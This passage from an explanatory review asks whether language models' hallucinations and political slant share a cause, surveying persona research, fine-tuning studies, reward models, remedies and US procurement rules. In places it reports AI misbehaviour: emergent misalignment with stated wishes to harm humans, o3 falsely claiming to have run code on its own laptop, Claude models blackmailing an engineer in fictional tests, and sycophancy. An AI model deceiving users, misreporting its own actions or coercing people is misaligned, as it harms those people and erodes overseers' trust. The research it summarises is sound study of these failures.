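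If training worked exactly like weighing evidence, each example would multiply a character's weight by the probability that the character would give that answer. Suppose a careful expert and a bluffer start with equal weights. The bluffer would give one kind of confident answer 60% of the time, and the expert would give it 20% of the time. One such example makes the odds 3 to 1 in favour of the bluffer, and four make them 81 to 1. Real training is messier, but the calculation shows how a few examples could affect much more than the model's answers on the subject they cover.

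The best-known evidence is a result called emergent misalignment. Models trained to write insecure code that users hadn't asked for went on to express a wish to harm humans in unrelated conversations. This no longer happened when researchers changed the training prompts to request insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that the request makes writing insecure code a sign of obedience rather than malice.

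Some hallucinations also fit the account well. OpenAI's o3 sometimes stated that it had run code on its own MacBook Pro, and a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Ignorance doesn't explain these well, since a model has plenty of information about what language models are. The Claude model described clothes because it was continuing the text as a human shopkeeper would.

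No choice of character, however, can supply a birthday that the model has no record of. Marks and colleagues compare some model errors to a novel in which a character says that water boils at 50°C because the author thinks so, and a model that doesn't know the birthday is like that author. The character can only affect whether the model guesses confidently or admits that it doesn't know. The character account therefore explains these errors only when combined with the theory of guessing, to which it adds a possible reason why some models guess more than others.

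### What the default character resembles

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for an internal representation of the Assistant character in three open models. They had each model play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five instructions. To get a vector for each role, they averaged the model's internal activity over the answers that fitted the role. They did the same for the model's default behaviour.

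The roles differed most along one dimension, which ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to professional ones such as evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant was only 3% of the range from the professional end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activity for the default Assistant minus the average activity across the roles.

Moving a model along this axis changed what it said about itself. Qwen 3 32B, told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. In the role of a debugger, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience. These are clear fabrications caused by a change of character, but they are about the speaker, so we can't infer from them whether a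 change of character would also affect how often a model invents other people's birthdays.

The axis seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues extracted it from two post-trained models and used it to steer the corresponding base models towards the Assistant end. Sentences beginning "My job is to" then described helpers such as therapists and consultants more often, and mentioned a spiritual or religious purpose less often.

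This suggests one way political slant could arise. If the Assistant draws on the writing of consultants, reviewers and teachers, and these groups lean left in the training text, it could pick up their politics along with their manner. The drop in religious purposes also suggests a left lean in the United States, where religious people are more likely to vote Republican. But this is an inference, because Lu and colleagues did not measure the politics of any role. In one of their models, Gemma 2 27B, the default was close to the trait "moderate" and far from "zealous". A calm and polite answer can still be slanted, for example by omitting the lost hours.

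They also found that models drift away from the default character in some conversations, mainly those about the user's emotional problems or the model's own nature, but stay close to it when asked for practical help. A neutral question about the minimum wage is more like a request for practical help, so if a character causes unprompted slant, it is probably the default one.

### The politics of the default character

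In an early test of the default character's politics, Fabio Motoki and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT's ordinary answers to a political questionnaire were closer to those it gave when impersonating a Democrat than to those it gave when impersonating a Republican. Later work on the Political Compass Test has mostly put the default character in the same region, economically left-wing and socially liberal.

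*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compares the default positions of seven open models on a political test with the positions they took when given 200,000 invented personas. The personas described people's jobs, backgrounds and interests, with no political label added. Across these personas, the answers of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters covered between 14% and 35% of the test's political map, and those of the largest models covered up to 49%. A model's default is therefore one of many positions it can produce, and a description of someone's work or hobbies can be enough to shift its answers.

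The researchers then added political labels. A right-wing authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction, usually further than a left-wing libertarian label did. If the default is already on the left, a left-wing label has less room to move it, just as progressive askers moved Törnberg and Schimmel's models less than conservative askers did. But in three of the four smaller models, the left-wing label moved the economic answers to the right. A lack of room can't explain that, so these models may have simulated the character poorly.

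Some evidence suggests that personas also affect accuracy. Bernardelle and colleagues cite earlier studies in which assigning a persona made models less accurate. The questions in their own test have no right answers, so the test can't show whether the personas that change a model's politics most also make it fabricate more.

A model given a political label may be reacting only to the word, without simulating a character. For this reason, *Navigating the digital spectrum* uses both short labels and longer descriptions of a persona's economic and social principles. If slant is part of a whole simulated character, the longer descriptions should also change the model's answers on issues they don't mention.

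### Directions for character traits

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. They extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe the procedure and repeat it on two small models:

1. Write five pairs of system prompts, one of each pair inducing the trait and the other suppressing it.
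2. Ask the model 20 questions under each prompt, which gives 200 answers.
3. Average the activity at one layer over all the tokens of each answer.
4. Subtract the average for the suppressing prompts from the average for the inducing ones.

In symbols, v = h⁺ − h⁻, where h⁺ and h⁻ are the two averages. Steering with v strengthens or weakens the trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper about such vectors, reports that they also predict and control the personality changes that follow training on narrow data. It suggests that the vectors act as gateways, which would explain why training sometimes changes a whole trait. Moving along one existing direction may be easier than learning a new habit for a single subject.

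The hallucination vector comes from answers in which a prompt told the model to make things up. A model that invents on request may differ internally from one that guesses because it lacks a fact, such as a date, so the vector may not capture unprompted hallucination. A political vector from prompts that demand partisanship may likewise fail to capture unprompted slant.

Izawa and colleagues extracted vectors for hallucination, evil, sycophancy, humour, passion and chronic helplessness. In each model, three attention heads in a single layer made large contributions to all six. Because these heads contribute to humour as well as hallucination, finding that they also contribute to political slant would be weak evidence that slant and hallucination have a common cause. The researchers call them Style Modulation Heads because they mainly affect style and have little effect on factual content.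 In Qwen2.5 7B, the most effective attention layer for hallucination was the one before the layer used for the other traits. Hallucination was also the only trait whose steering changed scores on a general-knowledge test by more than 0.5%.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between a hallucination vector and a political one. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) audits the effects of adding the sycophancy and hallucination vectors during further training, but it covers only harmful requests, general knowledge and the traits themselves, not politics. The comparison should be easy to make in Llama 3.1 8B, where Izawa and colleagues steered along the hallucination vector and Tam found a partisan direction.

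The result would be hard to interpret, though. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.64 between its vectors for "outgoing" and "careless", and −0.71 between those for "calm" and "careless". It attributes such values to language patterns and cultural stereotypes in the training text. Political writers often accuse the other side of lying. A vector for one party could therefore resemble the hallucination vector because its opponents write that it lies, even if the model is no more likely to invent facts when it takes that party's side.

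A low cosine would not settle the question either. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with vectors for critical roles, including a sceptic and a judge. Selected roles reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a vector built for that purpose in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model, although their cosines with that vector were low. The sceptic and the judge also introduced no errors on 16 test facts. The sample is small, but the result hints that changing a model's character can affect how much it agrees with users without affecting its knowledge.

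### How early the traits appear

If characters come from pretraining, their traits should be present before post-training begins. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested this on 17 saved stages of the OLMo 3 7B base model. Base models aren't trained to follow system prompts, so they described a person called Alex with a given trait and let the model continue the description.

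Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with their final versions, yet they could steer the finished assistant. The effect of the evil vector levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Apertus 8B, which had a different training mix, showed similar results, although its earliest available checkpoint was already 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

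This supports the claim that post-training works with traits that already exist. It is less useful for understanding fabrication and slant, because the four traits in the study were evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. In OLMo 3, training on rated answers weakened the effect of the evil and sycophancy vectors, whereas Ceron and colleagues found a stronger political lean in the finished versions of OLMo 3 than in its base model. The first study measured the response to steering and the second measured the answers themselves. Still, post-training evidently doesn't strengthen or weaken all of a character's traits together.

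### Training on one subject and testing on another

The most direct test of the account is to train a model on a narrow subject and see what else changes. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained three versions of GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. The answers were right-leaning for one version, left-leaning for another and balanced for the third. All were factually defensible and written in dry academic prose.

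The right-leaning version moved to the right on most other subjects, such as criminal justice and medicine, and the left-leaning version moved to the left. Answers about holidays and food also shifted, but less. Answers to questions with no political associations, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly changed. The pattern also appeared when the models had to choose between two options, with no other model judging the answers. Showing the original GPT-4.1 five of the training examples in its prompt shifted its answers in the same direction, but much less. This is what we would expect if the examples suggest a type of person and training makes the model more like that person.

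Other results fit a political character less well. Graham and colleagues also wrote prompts that probe for extreme views and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 (no extreme content) to 1:

| Training data | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| False food-safety advice | 0.63 | 0.60 |

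The right-leaning economics model scored 0.20 higher than the original model on the hard-left measure and 0.19 higher on the hard-right measure. A conservative economist would not become equally extreme in both directions. Many of the prompts push towards extreme content, so part of the increase may come from the model being more willing to go along with them. That can't be the whole explanation, because on eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?" the right-leaning economics model gave extreme answers 28% of the time and the original model never did.

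The food-safety results are the most direct evidence on whether falsehood and slant go together. Training on false advice made the model's political answers far more extreme, but almost equally so on both sides, so it gave them no clear lean.

In the opposite direction, training on accurate text that was one-sided or written in a different tone made a model less resistant to false beliefs. Graham and colleagues trained a version on marketing copy for food supplements in which every claim had research support but the selection favoured the product. Its score for challenging users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.59. The score fell to 0.58 when the training data was instead accurate food-safety answers in the tone of a wellness magazine, and to 0.10 when it was the false advice.

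This is among the better evidence for a connection between the two failures, but accepting a user's false belief is closer to sycophancy than to inventing a fact, and the selection in the training data was commercial, not political. In one example from the economics models, a right-leaning version was asked about the work of the political scientist Charles Murray and asserted that genetic differences explain most of the gap in IQ scores between Black and white people. Graham and colleagues class such claims as pseudoscience. Here, defensible but one-sided training led to a false claim that favours one side. Counting invented facts in the left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced versions would show whether one-sided training typically has this effect.

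### Predictions that could fail

One can explain almost any output after the fact by choosing a suitable character. A model could be playing a bluffer when it invents a date, an honest expert when it declines to give one, and a crank with no fixed party when false food advice makes it politically extreme in both directions. Marks and colleagues attribute some mistakes very unlike a human's, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to the model's limited ability to portray the Assistant. They may be right, but this explanation also protects the account from evidence that would otherwise count against it.

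Researchers can avoid the problem by naming the character before they train the model. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one version of Qwen2.5 32B to name favourite teams from coastal American states and another to name teams from the South, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. The prediction failed because both versions' political answers changed considerably in similar ways. For example, both became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion.

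Terry suggests that the training may have taught the models to express opinions at all, or made them less coherent. One model explained its full support for abortion with the words "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Even training on ordinary tasks can change a model's scores on political tests, according to *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025). A political shift after narrow training can therefore show that the model has adopted a new character only if the shift goes in the direction people would predict from the examples, as it did for economics but not for sports teams.

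A character with stable political views should also give compatible answers across questions. Yet most models in the Swedish writing tasks supported two gender proposals from opposite political sides, and Mistral Large rejected most of the Swiss referenda, including both progressive and conservative ones. Defenders of the account could reply that each format elicits a different character, but they would have to predict which character each format elicits.

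The account also predicts that the claims a model invents and the true facts it selects will lean the same way, because the same character would be choosing both. The news study by Wang, Cunningham and colleagues can't test this, because it reports the lean of the invented sentences but not of the supported ones.

For a fourth test, researchers could keep a model in character. Lu and colleagues do this by setting a minimum for how far the model's activity x lies along the Assistant Axis:

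x′ = x − v · min(x·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum. If τ is 5, the formula adds 3v when x·v is 2 and changes nothing when x·v is above 5. With suitable settings, this method reduced harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% in two models, without lowering their scores on four tests of ability. If unprompted slant belongs to the default Assistant, the method should make invented birthplaces and careers rarer but leave the slant in place. If slant fell as well, drifting out of character would be a more likely cause.

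None of these tests would show that fabrication and slant have a common cause within the character. To test for one, researchers could have the same model play four experts: a careful conservative, a careless conservative, a careful progressive and a careless progressive. They would ask each expert about well-known and obscure subjects, then count the invented claims and record which side each answer favours. If the expert's carefulness affected only the number of invented claims, and the expert's politics affected only the side favoured, fabrication and slant would be separate traits. If the careful experts on both sides also gave more balanced answers than the careless ones, some of the slant would share a cause with the fabrication.

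## Whether a remedy for one reduces the other

Developers already try to make models more factually accurate and more politically balanced, and each attempt is also a test of whether hallucination and slant share a cause.

Remedies such as abstention (having a model decline to answer when it doesn't know) and retrieval (giving it documents to consult) target hallucination. Slant has its own remedies, such as rebalancing the training data and training an even-handed character. Steering can target either failure, but is treated in the table as a remedy for hallucination. Each cell gives a remedy's predicted effect, under one account, on the failure it doesn't target.

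| Account | Abstention: effect on slant | Retrieval: effect on slant | Balanced data: effect on hallucination | Steering: effect on slant | Even-handed character: effect on hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing without knowledge | Falls on obscure subjects only | Falls on obscure subjects only | As common, but less one-sided | Falls on obscure subjects only | As common, but less one-sided |
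| Reproducing the training text | No change | Follows the documents | Fewer one-sided myths, as many confabulations | No change | No change |
| Shared internal features | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Going along with the user | Falls if the model learns to resist pressure | Little change | Little change | Falls, mainly for users with known politics | Falls if the character resists pressure |
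| One character with both traits | Falls | Little change | Falls if the new text has careful authors | Falls | Falls |

### Declining to answer

Abstention reduces hallucination. On SimpleQA, declining to answer whenever two answers disagreed cut the share of wrong answers from 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, by our calculation from Kalai and colleagues' scores.

The paper doesn't test the check on political questions, but like semantic entropy, the check misses problems that recur in every answer. It would make a chatbot decline to answer when its invented job figures vary, which removes a slanted falsehood, but not when it mentions only the higher pay every time. The check should therefore reduce slant on subjects the model doesn't know and leave it unchanged on familiar ones, as the guessing account predicts.

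Declining to answer can also add slant. A chatbot might answer questions about higher pay but say the evidence is too uncertain whenever someone asks about lost hours. It would make fewer false statements but lean further to one side.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on pairs of political requests from opposing sides and scored how evenly they handled each pair. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest refusal rate, at 9%, and the lowest score for even-handedness, at 66%. Grok 4 almost never refused and scored 96%. This is weak evidence about abstention, because refusing one request in a pair directly lowers the score, and refusing to write an essay is different from admitting ignorance. Still, a model that refuses more often is evidently not always more balanced.

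### Documents that bring their own slant

Retrieval supplies missing facts, but models can still make things up even when given the right document. All four models in the news study by Wang, Cunningham and colleagues did so, although the study was not designed to measure how much the articles helped.

Retrieved documents can also introduce a slant. When Triedman and Shmatikov gave their nine models outside arguments, they found that an authoritative source could easily sway a model's position. If a search about the minimum wage returns three trade union reports and nothing from employers, a model can quote all three correctly and still leave out the lost working hours. Readers could use the citations to check every sentence, but not to find out which reports the search had missed.

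A model's slant may follow the text it works from, whether that text is in its training data or in the prompt. Retrieving more documents on a subject should reduce hallucination as long as they are accurate, whatever their politics, but the effect on slant depends on which documents the search selects.

### Training for truth

If hallucination and ideological slant had a common cause, training a model to prefer true statements might also make it politically neutral. But Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* that models trained this way usually preferred left-leaning statements.

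They studied reward models, which developers use in post-training. A reward model reads a text and gives it a number, and developers then train the assistant to write texts that earn higher numbers. Reward models usually learn from people's choices between answers, but Fulay and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of true and false statements. The pairs came from four sources:

- TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions
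- FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia
- SciQ, a set of science questions
- 4,000 very obvious facts and falsehoods that language models had written

They trained three sizes of Pythia, an open model, on each source, which gave 12 combinations. To test for a political lean, they had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements, matched by topic and similar in style and length. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements received higher rewards on average. Larger models usually leaned further left.

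Political content in the training pairs is an unlikely explanation. Fulay and colleagues found it in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other sources, and they removed it before training. They also considered whether true statements and left-leaning ones share a style. For example, false statements and right-leaning ones might both use "not" more often. To test this, they trained a very simple model that uses only runs of three words. Of the four sources, its lean resembled that of the full models only on the obvious facts, so style may explain the result there. Without the obvious facts, at least eight of the remaining nine combinations still leaned left.

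The results by topic don't fit well with the idea that truth training favours the left because left-wing positions agree better with the evidence. The table shows how much more reward right-leaning statements received than left-leaning ones on each topic. We calculated each figure by adding the overall effect of political lean in the researchers' regression to the effect for that topic.

| Topic | Right-leaning minus left-leaning reward |
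|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.232 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.124 |
| Renewable energy | −0.111 |
| Immigration | −0.101 |
| Climate change | −0.066 |
| Minimum wage | −0.014 |
| Taxation | +0.031 |
| Death penalty | +0.151 |

The gap for labour unions, where many of the disputes are about values, is more than three times as large as the gap for climate change. If agreement with established facts caused the lean, climate change should have one of the largest gaps.

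The gaps are small. In the standard method for training reward models, if two texts' rewards differ by d, the higher-scored text has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)) of being preferred. A difference of 0.232 therefore gives odds of about 56 to 44. But raising those odds to the power of 10, as in the earlier example about raters, would make them about 10 to 1.

Training for truth did not produce neutrality, but we can't conclude that it produced the lean. A base model doesn't output reward scores, so we can't compare scores from before and after the training. Pythia may have leaned left already, since its pretraining text contains more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. GPT-3.5 may also have worded the left-leaning statements more like plain facts. Three ordinary reward models, trained on people's preferences, leaned left too, so the lean may have little to do with training for truth.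 Fulay and colleagues also did not use their reward models to train an assistant, so we don't know how such an assistant would answer a question about the minimum wage.

Among finished assistants, the two failures sometimes decrease together. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) mentions OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 showed less political bias than its earlier models. GPT-5-mini also gave far fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA than o4-mini. But OpenAI was working on both problems, so two separate remedies could explain both improvements. In Lee and colleagues' two Qwen models, the errors became rarer but more one-sided.

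### Changing the data or the model's activity

New training data can readily change a model's slant, but researchers seldom check whether it also changes the model's factual accuracy. Besides his left- and right-leaning versions of GPT-3.5, Rozado trained one on writing meant to reduce polarisation, and it scored closer to the centre on political tests. Neither Rozado nor Waight and colleagues, in their experiment with Chinese news, measured factual accuracy.

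The surname experiment by Wang, Dong and colleagues did not involve politics, but it is a better guide because models made fewer confident errors when the surnames were less informative. Weakening the link between party and policy in the training data might similarly make a model less confident when it guesses how a legislator voted on a forgotten bill.

A legislator's party does predict most votes, though, so a model trained on data changed to hide that connection would get more of its guesses wrong. It would hallucinate less only if it declined to answer instead of guessing. Some of what looks like slant in a model's guesses is useful knowledge about politics, which makes it hard to remove by changing the data.

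Steering experiments give no better support for a common cause of slant and hallucination. Siu and colleagues steered two models, which moved in opposite political directions as they hallucinated less. Tam removed a partisan direction but published no count of false claims.

### Telling a model to be neutral

The easiest remedy for slant is to instruct the model to avoid it. When researchers in the Stanford study of perceived slant told models to take a neutral stance, the models expressed more ambivalence, users found the answers less slanted, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. Anthropic also reports that a system prompt can substantially change how even-handed a model is.

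An instruction to be neutral contains no facts about the minimum wage. If it makes a model mention lost working hours as well as higher pay, the model already had information about both. This is evidence against missing information as the cause of slant on familiar subjects, as is Grok's sudden run of replies about South Africa.

The Stanford participants judged slant, not accuracy, so we don't know whether the neutral answers contained fewer errors. They might have, simply because an answer that says only that economists disagree makes few claims that could be false. A fair test would count errors per claim and include questions about obscure subjects, where the model can either guess or say it doesn't know.

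### Training an even-handed character

Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude on a set of written character traits, some of which concern politics. One is trying to answer so that nobody could "identify me as being a conservative nor liberal", and another is trying to respect traditional values as well as progressive views. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers that fit the traits. Claude's system prompt adds instructions, such as to avoid unsolicited political opinions and loaded terms.

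Anthropic measured the results with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair approaches one topic from opposite political sides, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. Some requests ask for persuasive essays, stories or jokes, and others ask about evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared the two answers for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It rated Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed 97% of the time, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

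A Claude model was therefore grading its own answers and those of its competitors. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two graders agreed on 92% of the pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar test. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, according to Anthropic's appendix. The tested models' settings also differed, since GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt and the others did.

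Anthropic did not measure factual errors, so the scores can't show whether character training affects hallucination. They also don't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the system prompt. Comparing the scores with the SimpleQA results gives little sign that even-handedness and factual errors are connected. Grok 4 and GPT-5 got similar shares of the SimpleQA questions wrong without the consistency check (47% and 44%), but Grok 4 scored seven points higher for even-handedness. This is weak evidence because it covers only two models.

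The test could even reward a model for inventing evidence. The grader judges how strong the evidence in each answer is, but Anthropic describes no step that checks whether the evidence exists. Suppose ten sound studies support one side of an issue and two support the other. A model could make its two answers look equally strong by leaving out eight of the ten studies, or by inventing eight more for the weaker side. Training a model too heavily on such a score could therefore reduce measured slant while increasing hallucination, the opposite of what we would expect if the two had a common cause.

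Even-handedness in this sense also differs from a lack of unprompted slant. In most of Anthropic's prompt pairs, the user signals a side, and the model passes if it serves both sides equally well. A neutral question has no opposite to compare it with. In the Washington Post's test, a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, still gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its short answers.

### How far good behaviour spreads

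Training a model to be fair about politics might also make it more careful about facts, if good behaviour learned in one area spreads to others. Anthropic researchers have published evidence for and against this.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked on a problem that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, the models could achieve a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer, and they sometimes did. The researchers compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to stop:

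- About 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar situations reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%.
- When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%. With more of this data, 85 million tokens in all, it fell to about 1%.
- Conversations in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas did equally well with only 3 million tokens. The resulting model also behaved best in a broader audit.

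The advice data worked even though it was much less like the tests. To prepare it, the researchers had a model rewrite each reply to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19%. They interpret this to mean that teaching the reasons for good behaviour works better than showing the behaviour alone.

By the same logic, teaching a model why it should represent a question fairly might also teach it not to state things it can't support. Kutasov and colleagues measured blackmail, sabotage and similar misconduct, but didn't test for political slant or mistakes about general knowledge.

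A side result from Kutasov and colleagues suggests that the form of training affects hallucination. They taught models about the constitution either through documents, like those used in pretraining, or through dialogues with the same content. Models that learned from documents recalled the constitution better and hallucinated less about it. The researchers suggest that when a model sees the assistant state facts that are new to the model, it may learn that the assistant habitually makes things up, but they say they don't fully understand the effect. If they are right, a company that used dialogues to teach a model the arguments of a neglected political side could reduce slant while making the model more likely to hallucinate.

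Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic about such training, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two assessments are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found narrow effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included situations like those in the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Misconduct was also more common when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even Opus 4.5 gave different answers depending on whether it was asked what Claude believes or what it believes itself. If training doesn't fully carry over from questions about "Claude" to questions about "you", we can't assume that training for political balance carries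 over to questions about birthdays.

The method in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) could show whether the same remedy reduces both hallucination and political slant. AI agents devised training remedies for ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, one at a time. The best remedies also worked on a new test of the same failure and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Testing each remedied model for hallucination and political slant would show whether remedies also transfer between failures. If the remedy for sycophancy reduced both, for example, that would support the idea that models make things up and slant their answers because they go along with the user.

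### Neutral by which standard

A factual error has a reference answer, so everyone can agree on whether a remedy has reduced the number of wrong dates. For slant, people first have to agree on what a neutral answer would be, and there are several candidates. They give different verdicts on the true answer that mentions only higher pay:

| Standard | Requirement | Verdict on the answer about pay |
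|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Serve opposing requests equally well | Neutral if a request from the other side gets an equally good answer about lost hours |
| Both sides every time | Include each side's arguments in every answer | Slanted |
| Balance of evidence | Give each claim the weight the evidence supports | Slanted if the loss of hours is well documented |
| Silence | Decline political questions | Not neutral, because the model should not have answered |

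In Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for equal treatment, but only 46% of its answers acknowledged an opposing view. A model can meet the first standard and fail the second by writing equally good one-sided essays for the left and the right.

Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that complete political neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable. They proposed eight ways to approximate it, including refusing to answer, presenting a range of reasonable views and being open about a model's leanings. Each has drawbacks. For instance, refusing leaves the user without information, and presenting a range of views can make a fringe position look respectable.

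The same difficulty affects the training data. Ceron and colleagues do not recommend equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents. An equal count would not reflect whether the documents are accurate, and documents balanced between American Democrats and Republicans would not be balanced for Swedish politics.

Whether a remedy for hallucination also seems to reduce slant can depend on how neutrality is defined. If neutrality means matching the balance of evidence, a model that learns more facts and reports them in proportion becomes less slanted by definition. The same training may make the model look more slanted if neutrality means always including both sides, because the model stops giving space to false claims.

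### Two principles in US purchasing rules

The US government treats truth and neutrality as separate requirements. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order issued on 23 July, tells agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan tools, and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

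The order's opening section nevertheless warns that built-in ideology can make a model's output less accurate. Its first example is an image model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, which the order attributes to training that put diversity above accuracy. If that is what happened, one decision by the developer caused both the slant and the falsehood, and reversing it would fix both, but it wouldn't fix errors caused by missing knowledge, such as a wrong birthday.

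The order lets vendors meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing ideological judgements, for instance by publishing the system prompt, but it offers no such alternative for truthfulness. The neutrality rule for developers also covers only judgements they build in intentionally, so a lean that a model picked up from its training text might not break it.

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, budget office director Vought (2025) set out how agencies should apply the order. He wrote that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. Agencies that want more information can ask vendors what they did to keep answers factual and, separately, for the results of bias tests, such as those using paired political prompts. Writing in Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting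 vendors evaluate themselves.

The order was still in force in October 2026, but agencies were applying it in different ways. In a memo of 20 October, the Pentagon repeated both principles, called compliance mandatory and supplied standard contract language (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). By then, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, had dropped most of the neutrality wording from its own contract clause.

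*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes that clause. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and must ensure that the models acknowledge uncertainty. The ban on building in partisan judgements is gone, but the government may still test models for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful. A company would therefore have to report an update that made its model noticeably more one-sided, even if the same update made it more accurate.
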